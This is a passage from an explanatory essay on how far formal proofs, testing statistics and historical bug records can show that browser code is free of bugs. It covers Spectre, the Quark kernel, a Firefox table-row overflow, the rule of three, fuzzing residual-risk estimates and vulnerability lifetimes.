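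Ebner's proof missed two bugs for a while because its model of the computer was too optimistic. The engine stores memory addresses in 48 bits. In the model, Linux only handed out addresses below 2³⁸, but on some processors they can go up to 2⁵⁶. The engine would have cut off the top bits of addresses that didn't fit and used the wrong memory. The engine also didn't check whether the processor had discarded its old copy of some code before running the new version. Ebner asked a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes. Once the agents had corrected the model of the computer, the proof failed at the places in the code that needed fixing.

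### Leaks through the hardware

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a feature of nearly all fast processors. While a processor waits for the result of a check, it guesses the result and continues, then discards the work if the guess was wrong.

Suppose a list has 10 items and a script tries to read item 5,000. The engine's code correctly checks the number and blocks the read. Before the check finishes, however, the processor may predict that it will pass, read whatever is in memory at that location, and load other data whose location depends on the value it read. The processor then cancels this work, but the other data stays in a fast store called the cache. Later reads of that data are slightly faster, so a script that can time them precisely can infer something about memory it was not allowed to read.

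The engine in this example has no bug in the usual sense, and a proof of its memory safety would be valid. Ebner's model runs one instruction at a time and doesn't include the processor's guesses or timing, so his theorem doesn't cover Spectre. As with the login page in the previous section, the leak shows up only when one compares the timing of different runs. To prove there is no leak, people would need a model of the processor's guesses, and manufacturers don't publish their designs in enough detail to build one.

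Browser makers responded by giving scripts less precise clocks and putting different sites in different processes, so that fewer secrets are within a malicious script's reach. They also have to decide which leaks matter. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* treats some timing attacks as security vulnerabilities and others as privacy vulnerabilities, depending on their effect and reliability. One timing attack used graphics filters to read the pixels of another site's content. A rule against all timing differences would be easy to state, but no useful browser could meet it, because some pages take longer to load than others.

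### Rules that depend on what the user understands

A browser should stop a page from passing itself off as someone's bank. Part of this requirement can be stated precisely. Sasse, King and colleagues specified the design of an experimental browser called IBOS and proved security properties of it, including some for the address bar. But a user can still mistake examp1e.com, with a 1 in place of the l, for example.com, even when the address bar is correct.

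Pages can also imitate the browser's own windows and buttons. The Debian operating system project lists a 2026 Chrome flaw that let a page fake parts of the interface in the payments feature if the attacker also tricked the user. Chrome's developers rated it low in severity. Whether such a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on what an ordinary user would notice, and we would learn more about that from an experiment with users than from a proof.

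### A table with too many rows

An AI model found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in one Firefox release in April 2026. Mozilla published twelve reports from its work with AI models that spring, and one of them shows how much the choice of specification matters.

In an HTML table, the rowspan attribute gives the number of rows that a cell covers. The HTML Standard caps it at 65,534, which fits in a 16-bit field, whose maximum is 65,535. But rowspan=0 means that the cell covers all the remaining rows in its part of the table. Zero is within the cap, and the browser then has to count the rows itself. Firefox stored that count in a 16-bit field, which overflowed when a table had more than 65,535 rows. If such a field keeps only the lowest 16 bits, a cell that covers 65,540 rows gets a stored count of 65,540 − 65,536 = 4.

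Fuzzers had missed this for years, although the page that triggers it is very short. Here is how some possible specifications would have fared:

- "Reading the attribute always gives a number from 0 to 65,534." This would have missed the bug, because Firefox read the zero correctly.
- "The cell covers every remaining row." This would have excluded it, since 4 is the wrong count. The standard does let browsers set limits to save memory, so Firefox could have refused the extra rows, but it could not have miscounted them.
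- "No number is ever stored in a field too small for it." This would also have excluded it, without any mention of tables.
- "The browser is memory-safe." This would have excluded any memory corruption that followed, but the browser could still draw the cell four rows high.
- "A content process cannot get at another site's data." This would have missed the bug, although it limits what an attacker could gain from it.

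The second specification works only if the proof is about the actual code. Many people would model a table using whole numbers with no upper limit, and the bug doesn't exist in such a model. The third specification is the best choice here because it takes one sentence, applies to the whole browser and stays the same when the HTML Standard changes. However, programmers would have to mark the places where they want numbers to wrap around, such as in some cryptographic code.

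### Proving a small kernel and isolating the rest

If a whole browser is too big to verify, its designers can try to make its security depend on only a small part of the code. Jang, Tatlock and Lerner did this in 2012 with a browser called Quark, described in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*. They took WebKit, the engine behind Safari, which had 969,109 lines of code, and ran each tab in a sandbox from which it could only send messages to a small kernel. The kernel has 859 lines of code, and its proof in Rocq (then called Coq) has 4,383 lines. The project took about six person-months.

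Jang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could take over a tab completely. They described each run of the kernel as a list of actions, such as receiving a request from a tab or opening a connection. Their specification defines the permitted response to every request. If a google.com tab asks for a connection to mail.google.com, the kernel opens it, and if the tab asks for one to bank.com, the kernel returns an error. They proved that the kernel's code can only produce lists of permitted actions, and then that every such list has certain security properties:

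- No tab can change how the kernel responds to another tab.
- No tab gets a direct connection to another domain.
- No tab can read or set the cookies of another domain. (Cookies are the small files that keep people logged in.)
- The address bar always shows the domain of the current tab.

Quark could run Gmail, Facebook and Google Maps, but it loaded ten popular sites 24% more slowly on average than plain WebKit. Its trusted computing base includes the operating system, the sandbox and the compiler for the kernel.

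However, the rules that Jang and colleagues proved are simpler than the ones the web uses. The most important of these is the same-origin policy, which keeps sites from reading each other's data. It lets a page display a picture from another site but stops the page's scripts from reading the pixels. Quark's kernel can detect that a tab has requested a picture, but not what the tab does with it afterwards, so Jang and colleagues would have had to reason about WebKit itself to verify this rule. They also left out some features that would have invalidated the theorems. Tabs couldn't send each other messages, and pages that combined logged-in content from several sites didn't work properly. They thought that a kernel that isolated the frames within a page, and not just whole tabs, could restore much of this functionality.

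Nobody seems to have taken Quark that far. By March 2017 it had not been deployed and nobody was maintaining it, according to a message quoted in *Has formal verification actually been useful in the real world?* (Frantz, 2017). WebKit has grown a lot since then. Open Hub counted 30.4 million lines in December 2025, though this probably includes many tests that the Quark figure left out. The great advantage of the approach is that growth alone wouldn't affect the kernel's proof. However, new kinds of communication between sites would affect it.

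Firefox and Chrome use the same strategy without the proof. Mozilla says that one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the attacker ends up in a sandboxed process that handles a single site. *MAD Bugs*, a series by the security company Calif, gives some idea of how much this helps. In April 2026, Calif's researchers used an AI model to attack Ladybird, a new browser that did not yet have these defences, and had a working attack within a few hours. They estimated that an equivalent attack on Chrome would take a team of specialists months and would still leave the attacker inside the sandbox. The gap is large, but this is one company's impression of two very different browsers.

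### Verified parts and the boundary between them

Firefox already uses verified cryptographic code from HACL*, a library with machine-checked proofs. Cryptography suits verification because a cipher is a short mathematical function that rarely changes. Still, A Strange Attractor reports that the code's style hindered its adoption, because the proof tools generated code that didn't look like the rest of Firefox.

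Sandboxes are another good candidate. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, verified the checker of a sandbox called LFI, which lets a program run untrusted machine code within its own process. The untrusted code gets a block of 2³² bytes, about 4 gigabytes, starting at an address B. Before the code runs, the checker rejects it if any of its instructions isn't on a list of permitted ones. In the simplest case, permitted instructions can only use addresses of the form B + w, where w is a 32-bit number. Since 0 ≤ w < 2³², the address is always inside the block, even if an attacker chooses w. A read that starts at the last byte could still continue past the end, so the sandbox leaves unused memory on both sides of the block, where any access stops the program.

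An ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are only about 4.3 billion of them. Sotoudeh and Yedidia's program went through them all and proved that each permitted one keeps the code inside the block. This took about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each of two versions of LFI. They found no bugs in the checker, although earlier versions had let through instructions that changed important values in unexpected ways. They did find missing details in LFI's written specification. The proof doesn't cover the code that answers the untrusted program's requests, or race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations.

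That last piece can be the weak point. Firefox runs some libraries from other projects in a sandbox inside a larger process, using a system called RLBox. RLBox marks every value that comes out of a library as untrusted, and Firefox's developers have to make sure that the value passes a check before the rest of the browser uses it. One of the twelve bugs that Mozilla published was a gap in the checks on values as Firefox copies them out of the sandbox. It allowed an attacker in control of a library to escape. (Mozilla calls these checks "verification logic", but they are ordinary code that runs with the browser, and not a proof.)

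A proof like the one for LFI would not have caught this, because it covers what the code inside the sandbox can do, and the mistake was in the trusted code outside. There is also no general rule for what the checks should accept. Suppose a library returns the number of letters in a piece of text. Whether 5,000 is a safe answer depends on how much space Firefox has set aside for the letters, so somebody has to write a separate rule for each value that crosses the boundary. Quark's kernel has less of this problem because it passes most messages along without looking inside them, but this is also why it couldn't enforce the same-origin policy.

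## How much testing can show about the absence of bugs

Nobody has verified more than a small part of any major browser, so developers rely on testing for the rest. A failed test proves that a program has a bug. Passing one test shows only that the program handled one input correctly, but a long run of passes also gives some evidence about untested inputs, and for ordinary use we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

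### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and testers try n inputs picked at random from the same source. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence, so testers commonly rule out every p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest p left is the solution of

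(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 passes, testers can be 95% confident that the program fails on at most one input in 1,000. They can never conclude that p is zero, because any number of passes is compatible with a small enough positive p.

The rule also works for hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement, testers would need to run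 it for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA. For a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait on average 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

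Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe about a program that has run for t hours without a failure. Under their model, the chance that it runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so after a thousand failure-free hours, the odds of another thousand are even. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the testing. To claim even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, the observer has to more or less believe it from the start.

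### Why fixing bugs doesn't close the gap

In practice developers fix each bug they find, so the program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli looked at a program from an earlier experiment, whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed that the trend would continue and that the program would handle ten inputs a second. To meet their stricter ten-hour target, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

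Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

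Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected waiting time falls to 1.3 years. Computing has also become much cheaper since 1993. A million processor cores could now run 3 billion hours of simulated flight in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their paper after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that much longer tests had become feasible. They still thought their basic message was valid, partly because doubts about the test set-up and the oracle matter more once the number of tests is no longer the main limit.

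### Ten thousand lines without a bug

To apply Marcus's criterion, we need the chance that a program has no bugs. Suppose programmers leave an average of d bugs per thousand lines, and that bugs occur independently of each other. The number of bugs in a 10,000-line program then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10d, and the chance of having none is e^(−10d).

| Bugs per thousand lines | Expected bugs in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
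|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% |

If bugs occur independently at an average rate of one per thousand lines, only about one 10,000-line program in 22,000 would be free of bugs. For an even chance of being bug-free, the rate would have to fall to about one bug per 14,000 lines, and for a 99% chance, to one per million.

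Real bugs probably cluster, because some programmers are more careful and some tasks are harder. For the same average number of bugs, clustering makes a flawless program more likely. If nine programs in ten had no bugs and the tenth had 100, the average would still be one per thousand lines, but 90% would be flawless. So a measured defect density, such as those in the next section, isn't enough to work out how often an AI would pass.

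Because Marcus wrote "reliably," judges would need to test the AI on more than one program. Suppose they used the standard that he and Brundage set for mathematical proofs, 20 successes out of 20. An AI that fails on one program in seven would still have about a 5% chance of passing, since (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the judges would need 299 flawless programs in a row.

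Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar case, in which a development method has worked all n times it was used. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 21/22, or about 95%, for n = 20. The 95% is a best guess about the next program, while the 14% is the worst rate that the evidence doesn't rule out. Both figures assume that the judges know the 20 programs are flawless. If they know only that the programs passed some tests, the true figures could be worse.

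### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three applies only if the test inputs resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. A browser that displays a million news pages correctly may still fail often when running online games.

The tests also have to be independent. Running the same 1,000 messages ten times still counts as only 1,000 tests. Real inputs often come in batches of similar ones, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites work showing that even small departures from independence can matter a lot.

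Another assumption is that the program stays the same. Firefox gets about 200 changes a day, so strictly speaking its testers are always starting again. Resetting the test count to zero after a failure and a fix throws away the evidence that the program failed. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule: keep the failure on record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose an assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will pass without a failure. This takes 4,602 tests if none fail, and 9,229 in total if one does.

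Salako and Muhammad's own contribution is for assessors who don't want to commit to such an exact starting belief. In their example, the assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of three ranges, and the calculation uses the least favourable belief that fits. Supporting the same claim then takes 46,861 tests instead of 4,602, about ten times as many. Salako and Muhammad agree that very high reliability often remains infeasible to demonstrate.

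Finally, the oracle has to detect every failure. If it misses half of them at random, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses a certain kind, as a memory checker misses Alice's mistake, the tests give no upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

### Attackers choose their own inputs

Let u(x) be the probability that an ordinary user sends input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in ordinary use is then

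p = Σ u(x)·f(x),

where the sum is over all inputs. Testing can show that this sum is small, but the sum can be small because the dangerous inputs are rare, even if there are many of them. As with Bob's function, an attacker needs only one of them to make the program fail every time.

Suppose a program fails on only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of an eight-byte field. At a billion random tests a second, testers would need 585 years on average to find it. An attacker who reads the code might notice the special case in an afternoon. The Firefox table bug in the previous section was similar, since hardly any legitimate page combines rowspan=0 with more than 65,535 rows.

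Browsers get far more use from their billions of daily users than any laboratory could arrange. Yet Böhme notes that one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest.

The 3/n limit doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers' inputs don't come from a fixed source that testers can sample at random. Testers could try to pick inputs the way attackers do, and fuzzing is partly an attempt at this, but they don't know how likely each attack is, and attackers respond to testing by looking where the testers didn't.

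### The probability of perfection

If a program never fails on any input, it doesn't matter who chooses the inputs. Some researchers therefore estimate the chance that the failure probability p is exactly zero, instead of trying to show that p is small. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure. A perfect system need not be correct, because it may depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways. Proving that a system meets its specification isn't enough to show that it is perfect, since the specification may be mistaken.

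They had in mind systems like the one at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels works only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, and one likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

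Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the chance that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, p_A, by the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect, p_B. The argument goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, so a failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever today's demand happens to be. Once we know p_A and p_B, learning that A failed today doesn't change the chance that B is imperfect.
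4. The chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

In practice, assessors don't know either probability exactly, and the same doubt may affect both, such as whether the engineers understood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the limit is about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Testing A enough to support the figure of 10⁻³ is quite feasible.

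Half of that total comes from C, so better channels could at most halve it. Common causes are also a danger in practice. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe while there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, but the one in control couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

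p_B is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple software with a formal specification, a proof and no failures in testing, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Checking these values would require knowing how often people find faults in systems with this much evidence behind them. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

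Testing alone provides limited evidence that a program has no bugs. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of being perfect and otherwise fails on one input in a million. If it passes 3 million tests, the chance that it is perfect rises to about 95%. But if an imperfect version would fail on only one input in a trillion, passing the same tests leaves the chance at about 50%. A single critical failure reduces it to zero.

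The two-channel limit is much weaker under attack. An attacker who can choose a demand on which A fails raises p_A to 1, so the limit in the example rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 100. Quark's designers likewise assumed that an attacker controlled a whole tab, so no amount of testing WebKit could make up for a flaw in the kernel.

### Estimating what the testers missed

Another approach estimates what testers have yet to find from the pattern of what they have already found. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed this method from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited catch. Each test input is like a captured animal, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species.

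Suppose a fuzzer has run n inputs, and f₁ of the paths have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is f₁/n. The estimate comes from treating a randomly chosen one of the n inputs as if it had come last. That input would have taken a new path only if no other input took the same one, which has probability f₁/n. If no input has caused a crash, any crash would be on a new path, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than this estimate.

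Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a tighter limit on the chance of a crash, about one in 42 million. But Böhme's method also shows how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to explore.

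For this he used a formula called Chao1, which estimates the number of undiscovered paths as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. At 24 hours f₂ was 42, so by the estimate about 107 paths remained and AFL had found 98% of the total. The percentage was close, but by the end of the week AFL had found about 300 more paths, almost three times the number estimated to be missing. It found no crashes all week.

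Böhme tested the method on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. He found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran longer. The estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files, and only to failures that its oracle detects. They also can't be checked against an exact answer. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that an efficient way to determine exactly which code a fuzzer can reach would solve the whole problem of software verification.

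A more specific difficulty is that AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them further, rather than sampling at random, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise during a run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analysed this effect and proposed estimates that allow for it. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), that work showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

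*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) re-examines the Good–Turing estimate when researchers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. It distinguishes the chance that the next input reveals a bug, the chance that it reaches any new code, and the average number of new pieces it reaches. Each is at most as large as the next, and can be much smaller. If one input in a million reaches a function with 50 new pieces, the average is 50 new pieces per million inputs, but the chance of reaching any new code is one in a million. Someone who treats the average as the risk could therefore greatly overestimate it. They could also underestimate the risk if they ignore the fuzzer's learning.

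Capture–recapture is a simpler method, borrowed from ecology, that software engineers have used mostly in inspections of code and design documents. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, so we might guess that her 15 are half of all the bugs, for a total of 30. Together they found 25 different bugs, so about five would remain.

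This assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a program has 20 easy bugs, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 bugs, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24, so the reviewers seem to have found nearly all the bugs, but about 16 remain. This problem could be worse with two runs of the same AI model than with two people, since the runs would probably miss the same bugs. If neither reviewer finds any bugs, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined, so a judge can't use it to determine whether the program is bug-free.

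## Defects in mature software: the record up to 2025

Many large software projects have kept public bug records for decades. These records show how many bugs people find and how long the bugs had been there. They are weaker evidence about what causes bugs, because nobody assigned programming languages or development methods to projects at random.

### How many bugs per thousand lines?

Programmers often quote a typical defect density, but the figures differ. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) lists 1 to 25 bugs per thousand lines from Steve McConnell, who wrote a programming handbook, and 12 from the researcher Chulani. In *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of the operating system OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter cite 3 to 6 for well-written code. McConnell's range is so wide that it fits nearly any program, and none of these figures means much unless we know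 when the bugs were counted.

A program's measured defect density depends heavily on whether bugs are counted during testing or after release. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a program of 22,444 lines in which testers found 110 bugs (4.9 per thousand lines) and users reported 2 after release (0.089 per thousand lines), 55 times fewer. For comparison, it cites a review by Shah and colleagues of 57 studies published between 1992 and 2010, which found a mean of 5.9 bugs per thousand lines for Java projects. The review doesn't consistently state whether the bugs came from testing or from use after release, so it's unclear which of the two figures to compare its mean with.

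Judging Marcus's criterion depends on the bugs left after testing. At 0.089 bugs per thousand lines, the formula in the previous section gives a 10,000-line program a 41% chance of having no bugs. But that rate is based on only two bug reports, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.32, which would make the chance between 90% and 4%. These estimates also ignore bugs that nobody reported.

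Counting rules also differ in other ways. *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019) divides the number of bug reports in a year by the program's average size that year. Other researchers divide the total number of bugs from all releases by the size of the last release, or by the number of lines that programmers changed. Most people count every line of text, but some count only the lines that produce machine instructions, as *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) explains. A program with 10,000 lines of text, 4,000 of them executable, and 20 known bugs has 2 bugs per 1,000 lines by the first rule and 5 by the second.

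*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) compared thirty years of bug records for the NAG Fortran library, a collection of mathematical routines, with common measures of code quality that are often assumed to predict bugs. None of these measures, including the use of "goto" statements and a popular measure of complexity, had a statistically significant relationship with bugs by itself. They still come up in court cases about software failures. The study covers only one library, but the library's routines have unusually clear specifications, so people could judge more reliably than usual what counted as a bug.

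Known vulnerabilities are much rarer than known bugs. Ozment and Schechter counted 140 vulnerabilities in 21.3 million lines of OpenBSD code, or 0.0066 per thousand lines. The bug rate they cite is several hundred times higher, at 3 to 6 per thousand lines. At these rates, a 10,000-line program would have 30 to 60 bugs but a 94% chance of having no known vulnerability.

### Does old code run out of vulnerabilities?

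Suppose a program starts with N vulnerabilities, and people have the same chance b of finding each one in any month. If the fixes add no new ones, then after t months people will be finding about N·b·e^(−bt) vulnerabilities per month, so discoveries slow down as fewer remain. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, looked for this pattern and mostly didn't find it.

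He used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to study Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities each. None of the four showed a clear fall in the discovery rate. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered a program. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. All 1,391 vulnerabilities together had a half-life of roughly three years, but this overstates the decline, because recently released programs couldn't yet have any old vulnerabilities.

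Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about publishing vulnerabilities. Let p be the chance that attackers would find a given vulnerability by themselves, C₁ the damage they would do while it was secret, and C₂ the damage they do once it is public, since many users are slow to install fixes. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂.

If the supply of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, p is close to zero, and publishing mostly helps attackers. Rescorla did not claim to have proved this. He said his data were "in quite bad shape", partly because people who report a vulnerability often check only recent versions of the program, which makes old vulnerabilities appear newer than they are.

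Ozment and Schechter searched OpenBSD's source code history to find when each vulnerability first appeared. Their study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years, from 1998 to 2005. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the first of these versions. People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. But the decline was slow, as half of the old vulnerabilities that people found had survived at least 2.6 years after that version's release. Only one of seven statistical models fitted well. It estimated that people had found 68% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40.

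The researchers chose OpenBSD because its developers were known for hunting vulnerabilities, so the decline may not carry over to Windows or Solaris. The old code still made up at least 61% of the last version studied and accounted for 62% of all the vulnerabilities reported during the study.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both systems, the density of known vulnerabilities mostly fell from release to release. The density in newly written code fluctuated with no clear trend, so they concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

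Part of the overall fall comes from the method. Suppose developers add 100 vulnerabilities every year and someone finds each one exactly four years later. The program always has 400 hidden vulnerabilities. But a researcher whose data end in December 2020 will know of all 400 that were present at the start of 2017, 300 of those present at the start of 2018, and only 100 of those present at the start of 2020, so the program will seem to get safer every year. Shi and colleagues warn that this may affect the last few releases. It probably affects older OpenBSD releases too, because a tenth of OpenBSD's known vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years.

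### Fewer bugs or less searching?

Even a real fall in discoveries is hard to interpret. People find roughly N × s × q vulnerabilities in a program each month, where N is the number hidden in it, s is the number of people searching, and q is the chance that one searcher finds a particular vulnerability that month. With N = 200, s = 10 and q = 0.5%, they find about 10 a month. If that later falls to 5, there may be only 100 left. There may also still be 200, if new ones have replaced those that developers fixed and half the searchers have moved to another program.

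The databases record only discoveries, so researchers can't use them to tell these cases apart. Rescorla noted that his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem. The highest density in their study, 33 vulnerabilities per million lines, was in code new to version 2.4, which added the encryption library OpenSSL. Security code may have more vulnerabilities, or more people may look for them there.

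Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, counted the people who fixed vulnerabilities in several projects, including Mozilla's, for which they had 292 vulnerability reports. At Mozilla, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could be because more effort leads to more discoveries, or because more discoveries require more people to fix them.

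A rising count is just as ambiguous. In 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL much like Bob's. People then examined OpenSSL much more closely and found many more vulnerabilities, even though the code was probably improving. Better tools also increase the count because they raise q, as when AI set off a surge of reports in 2026.

### How long vulnerabilities survive

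Researchers have also measured how long vulnerabilities stay in the code before someone fixes them. This measure depends less on how many people are searching than a count of vulnerabilities does. The largest such study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), examined 5,914 entries from eleven open-source projects in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For 1,171 entries, others had already identified the change that introduced the flaw. For the rest, the researchers estimated when the flaw was introduced from the age of the lines that the fix changed. These estimates were often wrong by years for a single vulnerability, but the errors nearly cancelled out across large groups.

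| Project | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| tcpdump (a network tool) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All eleven projects' vulnerabilities | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Other studies mostly agree that vulnerabilities last for years. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found a median lifetime of 4.2 years in three cryptographic libraries. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time before disclosure at just over four years, though its method probably overstates this. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects lasted more than a year.

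The figures depend heavily on how researchers date a flaw. Shi and colleagues got a median of 308 days for Firefox, less than a third of the figure in the table. When a fix changes several lines, their main method uses the date of the newest one. In one OpenBSD case, the fix deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines dated from 2017 and one from a version released in 2009. The vulnerability was either a few months or more than eight years old, depending on which line is used to date it.

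Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, this curve implies that about 9% of the vulnerabilities people eventually find last more than ten years. The average was also rising by about 43 days a year. The curve stretched but kept its shape, so the researchers thought it more likely that developers were adding vulnerabilities as fast as they were fixing them. If developers had been adding fewer and working through a backlog of old ones, young vulnerabilities should have made up a shrinking share and the curve should have changed shape.

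Their one encouraging finding was that vulnerable lines were younger on average than other lines, and that the gap was growing in Chromium. They suggested that code older than a certain age might eventually be almost free of vulnerabilities. Another possible explanation is that people had stopped looking for vulnerabilities in old code. The decades-old bugs that AI systems found in 2026 make this more plausible.

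Fuzzing had no visible effect on vulnerability lifetimes in the Linux kernel. Modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016, and the researchers expected them to uncover a batch of old memory bugs and then catch new ones quickly. That would have made the lifetimes of memory bugs rise and then drop, but they followed the same trend as those of other bugs. In the kernel's USB code, a fuzzing project reported one batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzer later found more. Fuzzing was still useful. One fuzzer had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, but most of those bugs never got a CVE number, so they weren't in the data.

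### Removing a whole class of bug

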